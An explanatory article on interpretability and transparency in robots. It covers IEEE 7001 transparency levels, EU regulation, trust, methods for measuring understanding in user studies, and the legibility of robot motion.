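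Rudin agrees that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into these systems without losing accuracy. Rudin also accepts that some high-stakes decisions may require a complete black box, but reports never encountering such a decision in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance. Those fields don't include robotics, and Rudin was writing before vision-language-action models existed, so I don't think the argument settles the matter for camera-driven robots.

 

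Engineers can compromise by letting a network recognise objects and a readable planner choose the route. The planner's part in a decision is then easy to check, but the hospital robot's fault was in its sensing, which would still be hard to understand. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods do at the same task. Robot makers would then have to measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability before claiming that it exists.

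### Information and understanding

Transparency, in the sense of available information, is easier to provide than understanding. A company can publish its robot's code, logs and network weights without helping a passer-by learn why the robot stopped. Sheh and Monteath say that a printout of a network's weights and activity would be useless for all but the most trivial problems.

Publishing a model helps people interpret it when secrecy is the obstacle. Rudin notes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Judging by its documentation, she says, COMPAS is only secret, so people could probably interpret it if its owner released the formula. A vision-language-action model with published weights is still a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow.

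Some authors use "transparency" more broadly. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) defines transparency in self-driving cars by how observable and predictable their operations are, so its definition includes what a person can do with the information. The effect of information also depends on how it is presented. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, found that three groups of stakeholders wanted much the same things from transparency, but current practice served them unequally. It suggests that how the information is designed and communicated may matter more than differences in what people want.

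### Grading transparency

*IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), published by the engineering association IEEE as IEEE 7001-2021, sets out a way to grade transparency for different people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and meaningful to that stakeholder.

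The draft has separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For robots, the levels for users and investigators are roughly these:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing the robot's behaviour | A device that records and replays the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
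| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators builds on the one below it, while a designer can provide a higher level for users without the lower ones. Bystanders get less information, starting at level 1, where a robot must identify itself as an autonomous system. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers receive evidence of how the manufacturer tested the robot, and at higher levels they also receive its source code. Lawyers receive records such as an ethical risk assessment.

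For the hospital robot, a level 2 log would contain the scanner's false readings. Level 3 would add the choice of the long corridor, and level 4 would add the reason for that choice, which was the blocked flag. An investigator would still have to compare the readings with the camera images to discover that the flagged corridor was empty.

The definition is close to Miller's because it mentions causes and a particular person. But an assessor checks only whether the system has the feature required for each level, so a robot with a working "why" function can reach level 3 even if its users misunderstand the answers. A system also complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading.

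The people drafting the standard disagreed about whether a log is enough or whether the information needs context, such as an explanation provides. An explanation generated by the system is an interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias. A raw log avoids that risk by leaving the interpretation to the reader, which suits an investigator who has time to study it better than a nurse who needs to understand the decision quickly.

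### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many robots but excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, including ordinary self-driving cars. Under the ergonomics requirements in Annex III, makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying autonomy must, where relevant, adapt them to communicate to operators "in a comprehensible manner" what the machine is going to do and why.

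The provision requires information in a form that people can understand. The word "comprehensible" brings it closer to interpretability than a duty to publish would be, but the provision doesn't set a test of whether operators have understood. It also concerns planned actions, so it doesn't clearly entitle anyone to information about past ones. The duty to communicate is owed to operators, and the provision doesn't mention bystanders.

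The same annex also requires these machines to be able to record data on safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. The only stated purpose is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find the cause. Even if such a record existed, this provision would not give either of them access to it.

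Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is a transparency rule for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations or people using them professionally, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions. This too is a requirement to provide information, but whether the information is adequate depends on what deployers can understand from it.

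The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk because they are certain regulated products or safety components of them. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of these rules, including Article 13. The European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the effect will depend on the precise wording.

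Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, was probably the part of the Act that came closest to requiring understanding. It obliged companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about the AI they used. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A legislator can check whether a company has supplied a manual or a training course much more easily than whether a forklift driver has understood it.

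### Trust

Trust is a person's attitude towards a robot, and it can rest on things unrelated to the causes of the robot's decisions. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people considered robots that approached quickly more trustworthy, possibly because fast robots were more noticeable. In the same study, humans who approached quickly were considered less trustworthy.

According to Lipton, trust in a model could mean confidence that it performs well, in which case a good record should be enough. Someone who hands over control may also care about which cases the model gets wrong. For example, a delivery robot and a porter could be late equally often, but the robot would still need more supervision if it was late on trips that any porter would find easy.

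Understanding a system can also be a good reason to trust it less. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, presumably because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who understood this would rightly hesitate to use the model to decide who needs treatment first. Likewise, a passenger who learns that the car brakes for shadows has good reason to be more careful on a sunny road lined with trees.

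A rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation has worked. Winfield and colleagues say that transparency should both build and calibrate users' confidence, but they also cite a study in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. The two aims can conflict. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* suggests that in fully automated cars, transparency may serve mainly to increase trust and comfort rather than safety. A soothing voice could also increase trust and comfort without explaining any of the car's decisions.

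### Should an explanation be acceptable or true?

Sheh and Monteath defend something close to this for service robots. They distinguish introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from post-hoc rationalisations, which are constructed afterwards to fit the behaviour. They argue that when a service robot surprises its user, an introspective explanation is unnecessary. It may be better to choose one that the user is "more likely to understand or accept over what is true", provided that it plausibly explains the behaviour the user is likely to see. But for accident investigations and legal compliance, they think people need the true reason.

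The user wants to be comfortable with the robot and use it well, and a simple story that fits the robot's behaviour may help with both. If interpretability meant only the ability to predict a system's results, as Kim and colleagues define it, even a false story would increase it by giving the right predictions.

By Miller's definition it doesn't, because the user has not understood the cause. The phrase "understand or accept" also fails to distinguish selecting a true cause from giving a false one that the user will accept. People normally explain things by selecting a true cause that the listener can use, as a robot does when it mentions the dirt to the nurse and leaves out the cost of the long corridor. In one of Sheh and Monteath's examples, a robot explains a detour by saying that Fred told it to go that way last week. This is an excellent explanation if Fred did and the robot learned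 from it. But if the real cause was dirt on the scanner, the nurse will talk to Fred instead of cleaning the scanner.

Their division between service robots and investigations is also hard to maintain in practice, since a surprising detour may be the first sign of a fault. They acknowledge that knowing which kind of explanation one has is vital when correcting faults, and that users may be unable to tell. The IEEE draft would rule out deceptive explanations from any robot, because it requires the information to be honest. A service robot could still offer comfort, as long as it didn't present the comforting words as the cause of its actions.

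### The terms compared

| Term | What it is a property of | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A robot's decisions, for a particular observer | Ask the observer what caused a decision and what would have changed it, then compare the answers with the robot's actual workings |
| Task performance | A robot in a given setting | Count late deliveries, collisions and other failures |
| Faithfulness | An explanation | Change the cause it cites, in the robot or a simulation, and see whether the decision changes |
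| Transparency | The information available about a robot | See whether a given person can obtain the logs, code or answers |
| Trust | A person's attitude to a robot | Ask the person, or observe when they hand over control and when they step in |

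## How do user studies measure whether people have understood?

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from what people do or say in a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort these tests into three levels by how closely they resemble real use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation gives real users a real task. For the hospital robot, technicians might try to find out why deliveries are late, with and without the robot's explanations. This provides the strongest evidence, but it takes up specialists' time and needs a working robot. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers on the internet might watch clips of the robot and predict what it will do next. *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model, and treats fewer rules as better. The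 penalty that CORELS puts on each rule is such a proxy.

Proxies take little effort to use, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. Without such experiments, a proxy reflects only the researcher's guess about what people find easy to follow.

### Predicting what the robot will do

In a forward prediction test, participants see a situation, sometimes with an explanation, and predict what the system will do. The researcher marks a prediction correct if it matches the system's actual output, even if that output is a mistake, such as a robot driving into a glass door.

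Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a fork and can go left or right. Two groups of 100 people learn about the robot, one with explanations and one without. Each person then watches a clip that stops just before the fork and makes one prediction. In the group without explanations 55% are right, and in the group with them 75% are right. Guessing alone would give 50%, so the researcher corrects for chance:

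corrected score = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing).

The corrected scores are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses, 10 people in the first group know it and 45 of the other 90 guess correctly. In the second group, 50 know it and 25 of the other 50 guess correctly. The explanations raised the number of people who know the answer from 10 to 50, which is easy to miss in the raw percentages.

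Suppose both groups also rate how satisfied they are with what they learned about the robot, and both average 5.2 out of 7. A researcher who collected only the ratings would conclude that the explanations made no difference.

With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gain in prediction accuracy runs from about 7 to 33 points. Guesses may also be correct more than half the time. If the robot goes left in three-quarters of the clips, someone who always answers "left" will score 75% without knowing anything about the robot.

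### Right predictions from a wrong belief

Suppose the warehouse robot normally goes left, but goes right if its camera detects a traffic cone in the left lane. The cleaners put out a cone whenever there is a puddle. A worker who has watched the robot for months believes it avoids puddles.

| Left lane | What the robot does | What the worker predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | left | left |
| Puddle and cone | right | right |
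| Puddle, no cone | left | right |
| Cone, no puddle | right | left |

As long as the cleaners do their job, only the first two situations occur and the worker is always right. In a test with 18 ordinary clips and two unusual ones, the worker would score 90%, or 0.8 after correction for chance. With equal numbers of all four situations, the worker would score 50%, which corrects to zero. The mistake matters when a cleaner forgets the cone, because the worker will expect the robot to go round the puddle and the robot will drive straight through it.

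*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

Counterfactual prediction tests the belief more directly. The researcher shows the worker the robot going right and asks what it would have done without the cone. The worker answers that it would still have gone right, because the floor is wet. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a related test in which people say what would have to change to change the system's output.

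To score these answers, the researcher has to know what the robot would have done without the cone. This usually means removing the cone, in the warehouse or in a simulation, and running the robot again. The question should say that the puddle is still there, because "if the cone were gone" may suggest that someone has mopped it up. Asking about the cone also hints that it matters, so a good test includes questions about things that don't affect the robot's decision, such as a poster on the wall.

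### Asking people for the cause

The most direct test of interpretability in Miller's sense is to ask people why the robot went right rather than left, and compare their answers with the known cause. Researchers can offer a list of causes or let people answer in their own words. A list makes scoring easy, but people may recognise a cause they would never have thought of. Free answers avoid this but favour people who express themselves well. Either way, someone who has just read "cone detected" can repeat it without being able to use it, so it helps to add a counterfactual question.

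Diagnosis tests whether people can use what they know. The researcher introduces a fault, such as dirt on the hospital robot's scanner, and records whether participants notice a problem and whether they find its source. The two need separate scores, because a nurse may see that the detour is odd without knowing that the scanner caused it. A technician can also find the fault by trying one repair after another, so success doesn't always show understanding. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) describes a variant without a real fault, in which participants list reasons a system might fail.

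Researchers also try to bring out a person's whole mental model. Participants may explain the system aloud, draw a diagram of it or criticise someone else's explanation. Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking the result into separate statements and counting how many of them also appear in an expert's explanation. In their example, an explanation of a car's cruise control contains six statements, such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed. An explanation that includes three of the six is 50% complete. This percentage gives crucial and minor statements equal weight, and it leaves out false statements unless the researcher counts them separately.

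These descriptions take a long time to collect and score. Explaining something also helps people learn it, so the test can improve the understanding it is supposed to measure. Different tests can also give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. They recommend using more than one method, and asking people who make predictions how confident they are and why.

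People can also misread the explanation itself. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that tests of prediction, error detection and decision-making don't directly show whether users understood an explanation. People often mistake the explanation of one decision for a general rule. For example, a worker who learns that the robot went right because of a cone may conclude that it avoids cones everywhere, though it may not react to them in the right lane.

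### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. The researchers kept the predictions nearly identical so that only the presentation differed.

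In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten ordinary apartments and two odd ones. (About a fifth of them had no model, as a comparison.) For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *u*ₘ the person's guess at it and *u*ₐ the person's own estimate, the two main scores are

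error in predicting the model = |*m* − *u*ₘ|

distance from the model's advice = |*m* − *u*ₐ|.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. They only had to apply a simple formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, even though the model was more accurate than the people using it.

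The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it counted every bathroom at full value. A large gap between a participant's estimate and the model's was therefore a good sign. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to its bad prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

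The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In a later experiment with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Showing the weights made no significant difference among those who saw the warning, but did the same harm as before among those who didn't. The harm also didn't appear in an experiment where people estimated every price before they saw the model, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment carefully.

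Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied only one simple kind of model and one task. Their task also doesn't fully test understanding, because a person can correct a price without knowing why the model got it wrong. Still, the study is strong evidence that a good forward prediction score doesn't guarantee that people will catch mistakes. An operator reading a screen full of route costs may likewise fail to notice that the corridor is empty.

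### Performance on the real task

Researchers can also measure how well a person and a system perform together. For a human-robot team, they might count completed deliveries, or how often the operator correctly judges whether to step in. Employers care most about this joint performance, but on its own it is weak evidence of understanding. A team may do well because the robot rarely fails, or because the operator has learned to leave it alone.

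Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared team performance with forward prediction. (Their "proxy tasks" are prediction tasks for people, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim's proxies involve no people.) Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal. The AI was right 75% of the time. Each participant who received explanations saw two kinds, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

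In one experiment, people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help.

| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Judging the meal (65 people with explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more | examples (58%) | ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | examples (62%) | ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% with examples, 41% with ingredients | 63% with examples, 48% with ingredients |

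The preference reversed when people judged the meals themselves. They preferred and trusted the explanations that made them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. They think the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, while people judging meals could accept the AI's answer without thinking hard.

They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Eight preferred the examples, as participants in the prediction experiment had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, this standard way to study mental models may not show how people behave when they aren't asked to talk.

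These experiments don't show that forward prediction is useless. The prediction scores didn't show a difference that appeared in the other task, but they didn't favour the wrong explanation. The AI was also simulated, so its explanations described no real process for participants to understand. For robots, a prediction test in a quiet room may overestimate what a busy operator will get from the same explanation.

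Overall accuracy can also hide a harmful effect, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust separately. False trust here means accepting a wrong answer from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. People with some knowledge of a problem did best when they saw points for and against the answer, and a summary of the model's reasoning harmed them more than any other kind of explanation. People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with any of the explanations than with the answer alone. A robot study that averages results from engineers and first-time visitors could hide differences like these.

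### Time and effort

Researchers often record how long people take to answer, but response time is hard to interpret without accuracy, because a quick answer may come from someone who understands or someone who isn't trying. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which Lage and colleagues measured time, accuracy and satisfaction together. Satisfaction fell as explanations became more complex.

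Studies usually measure workload by asking people to rate how demanding the task was. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction experiment, people rated the lists of ingredients as slightly more demanding than the examples, at 2.94 against 2.79 out of 5. Less effort isn't always better, since a message like "all systems normal" is easy to read but may leave an operator unprepared when the robot stops.

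### Ratings of satisfaction and understanding

In Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale, people rate how much they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that they understand it, that it seems complete and that it helps them judge when to trust the system. The researchers asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which statements were necessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. Answers were highly consistent across the statements (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, was 0.86). But this doesn't show what the scale measures, because people who liked an explanation for its friendly tone would also answer consistently.

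Eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations to test whether the scale could distinguish between them. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse, partly incorrect and full of irrelevant details.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which people *feel* that they understand, and treat actual understanding as something to measure separately. Researchers go wrong when they use satisfaction as evidence of understanding. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text from a language model to visual explanations increased both perceived understanding and perceived trust, but these ratings don't measure whether anyone understood the AI's decisions better.

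Asking people for several ratings of an explanation may not reveal much more than a single rating. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of qualities such as completeness, consistency and trust largely rose and fell together across 30 scenarios, possibly because people were reporting the same general impression each time.

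### Explanations with no content

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Three groups of ten people used it to plan meals for a mother. One group received no explanations. Another received empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third learned that the app used these details to calculate things like calorie needs.

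Trust ratings were similar with empty and real explanations, and generally lower without any explanation. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten with real ones. The explanations may also have affected behaviour. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, while four people in each of the other groups did. Because there were so few participants, Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically.

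A larger experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), has since supported part of this. In it, 189 people chose the best age for someone to start drawing US Social Security benefits. After each practice question, one group saw a real explanation, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read only that the best age depended on the factors provided, and a third saw no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

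| | Real explanation | Empty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error per choice, in years | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |

Shymanski and colleagues tested how well people had learned to solve pension problems. The group with real explanations did significantly better than the group with empty ones, but was equally satisfied with the AI agent. It also differed significantly from the group without explanations in the bonuses participants earned, but not in average error. Because the task was about pensions, the result applies to robots only indirectly, but it shows that a test can detect a difference that does not show up in satisfaction ratings.

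Empty or poor explanations don't always make people trust or follow a system more. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation did not increase reported trust in any condition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that fewer people followed an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs when given plausible but unfaithful explanations than when given none. People may accept an empty explanation more readily when they can't check it, as with the nutrition app, but these studies differ in too many ways to settle that. Eiband and colleagues' suggestion that studies include a group with empty explanations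 is still a good one, because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given any explanation.

### The illusion of understanding

People often think they understand a zip or a bicycle until they have to explain one. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the usual procedure, described in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people rate their understanding of something, write a step-by-step causal explanation of it, and then rate their understanding again. A fall in the ratings indicates the illusion.

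Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people given explanations of an AI. Participants studied a table of loan requests in which colours showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the AI's estimate of the risk. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7, wrote down how the AI worked, answered eight prediction questions and then saw their results.

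The online participants rated themselves 4.33 on average before they saw any explanations, 4.75 afterwards and 3.64 at the end. Of the online group, 72% ended with a lower rating than they gave after studying the explanations, as did 63% of the supervised group. They had reason to lower their ratings, because the online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, when guessing would have given 1.86. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is all eight correct, those scores are about 0.13 and 0.16.

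Part of the fall in ratings may be disappointment at a poor mark. Online, the ratings hardly moved until people saw their results. But in the supervised group, the average fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as people had written their explanations, before anyone had marked them. This is closer to the original illusion, and it suggests that user studies could easily be improved by asking for an explanation before asking for a rating.

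Chatbots may strengthen the illusion. In the preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding*, Aslanov (2025) asked 102 university students to explain everyday things such as how zips work. Students who got their information by questioning a chatbot overestimated themselves the most and wrote less accurate explanations than students who received the same texts directly. The experiment concerned general knowledge, not the chatbot's own decisions, but a robot that answers questions in fluent sentences could have a similar effect.

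*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. It also cites work in which explanations helped people judge themselves more accurately by showing where the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

### Testing people on robots

To score a participant's answer about why a robot made a decision, researchers need to know what caused that decision. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) examines work on robots that model what people are thinking, and finds that it rarely assesses whether explanations match the robot's real internal reasoning. If a script or a hidden operator controls the robot during an experiment, participants can form a convincing theory of its behaviour, but the robot has no decision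 process against which researchers could check that theory.

Experiments that show people videos of a robot are cheaper and easier to control than live tests. Hundreds of people can watch the same near-miss without anyone getting hurt. But the framing of the video limits what viewers can see, and they have no reason to fear the robot. In a live test, people have to decide where to look while the robot moves around them, though the robot may not behave the same way each time. A sensible compromise is to compare explanations on video with many people, then test the best ones on a real robot.

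A test should also allow only as much time as people would have in practice. If a pedestrian has two seconds before a car reaches the crossing, an answer after ten seconds should count as a failure.

Novelty can also distort ratings. Someone who has never met a robot may spend the first few minutes looking at its face or arms, then rate it highly because the experience was fun. After a month, the same person may be bored with the explanations, or may have learned the robot's habits without them. Researchers can't distinguish a lasting benefit from a good first impression in a single session, so they need to test people again weeks later.

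Many robot studies are also small, and some rely on ratings. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that decides whom to address in a group. The study had 20 participants online and 12 in person, and the online participants rated how much the explanations helped them understand the robot. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) asked people whether they trusted an autonomous system and which explanation they preferred.

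With ten people per group instead of 100, the 20-point gain in the warehouse example would have a confidence interval from about −21 to 61 points, so the explanations could have done considerable harm or a great deal of good. A researcher would need roughly 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Asking each person many questions reduces the number of people needed, and so does testing everyone both with and without explanations. But people who see the explanations first will carry what they learned into the half of the test without them.

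## Can people tell from a robot's movement what it is doing and why?

Most people who share a corridor with a robot never receive an explanation from it, so they watch it move and draw their own conclusions. Miller's definition allows for this, since an explanation is only one way to bring about understanding. Roboticists often call behaviour interpretable when it fits the observer's expectations, or informs the observer, without words. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write that a robot whose behaviour might surprise someone can either conform to that person's expectations or use words to correct them, and they call the second option model reconciliation.

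Researchers who work on this use three main measures:

- *Legibility* is how quickly and surely an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement.
- *Predictability of motion* is how closely a movement matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.
- *Explicability* is how close a robot's plan is to what the observer expects, given the observer's beliefs about the robot's task and abilities. Those beliefs may be wrong.

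Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability can conflict, because legibility depends on inferring the goal from the movement and predictability on inferring the movement from the goal. Roboticists had assumed that if a robot moved as people expected, its goal would be clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

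### Scoring a movement

Psychologists call the expectation that others will pursue their goals efficiently the principle of rational action, and people seem to apply it to robots too. Dragan and colleagues express it with a cost *C*, which is higher for less efficient movements. The cost could simply be the length of the path. If the observer knows the goal, the most predictable movement is the one with the lowest cost, and the score falls exponentially as the cost rises:

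predictability of motion = exp(−*C*).

Legibility takes more steps to calculate, because the observer has seen only the start of the movement and has to work out the goal. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(goal | path so far) ∝ *P*(path so far | goal) × *P*(goal).

*P*(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. To find the other factor, imagine every path the robot could take to that goal and give each a weight of exp(−*C*), so that inefficient paths are possible but unlikely. The factor is the share of the total weight that belongs to paths starting the way the observer has seen. Nobody can add up every possible path, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum using only the most efficient path in it. This gives

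*P*(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost) × *P*(goal),

where

extra cost = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal.

The extra cost is how much effort the robot has wasted if it really is heading for that goal.

Suppose a robot arm could be reaching for either of two cups. The observer considers them equally likely, and the most efficient path to each has a cost of 10. The arm is in fact reaching for the left cup, and the table compares two possible movements toward it, early in the reach.

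| | Direct path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 4 | 4.3 |
| Lowest cost from here to the left cup | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Lowest cost from here to the right cup | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Extra cost if the goal is the left cup | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Extra cost if the goal is the right cup | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Probability of the left cup | 0.60 | 0.82 |

For the direct path, the two goals have weights of exp(−0.1) = 0.905 and exp(−0.5) = 0.607, so the probability that the left cup is the goal is 0.905/(0.905 + 0.607), or about 0.60. For the curved path, the weights are 0.741 and 0.165, so the probability is about 0.82.

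The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement and gives more weight to early moments. If the movement lasts a time *T*,

legibility = ∫ *P*(true goal | path up to *t*) × (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*.

As a rough illustration, suppose three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1. A path that gives the true goal a probability of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95 at those moments scores 0.63. A path with probabilities of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.97 scores 0.79, although both paths make the goal almost certain by the end.

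The curved path is less predictable because it is less efficient. If the arm completes each movement as efficiently as it can, the total cost is 10.1 for the direct path and 10.3 for the curved one, which makes the curved path's predictability score about 18% lower. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that a path can become more legible by fitting the true goal better or by fitting the other goals worse. In this example, the curved path fits the left cup, the true goal, slightly worse than the direct path does, so all of the gain in legibility comes from fitting the right cup worse.

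Legibility and predictability don't always conflict. If there is only one cup on the table, the direct path is as legible as any other. With three cups in a row, the direct path is the most legible way to reach the middle one, because a swing to either side would suggest a different cup.

However, the formula can give a very wasteful path an excellent legibility score. The cost so far is the same whichever cup the arm is reaching for, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Dragan and Srinivasa show that in a simple case with two goals, a planner can keep raising the score by pushing the path further and further out.

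### Testing the scores on people

Dragan and Srinivasa report an experiment in which 432 people recruited online watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The researchers cropped out the person's head so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes.

Some participants learned the goal in advance, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the legible path. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came. The legible path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random moments. Both results support the theory, but the choice of path explained only about 2%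 of the variation in each measure.

HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct path more predictable than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formulas need a cost function that matches what the observer expects, and these observers did not agree on how an unfamiliar robot would move.

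In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited the cost of the path to stop a planner from exaggerating too much. They tested seven versions of the dot's path on 297 people. Legibility rose as the limit increased to 40 but did not improve further at limits up to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and had to name the goal. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

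### When the observer doesn't know the possible goals

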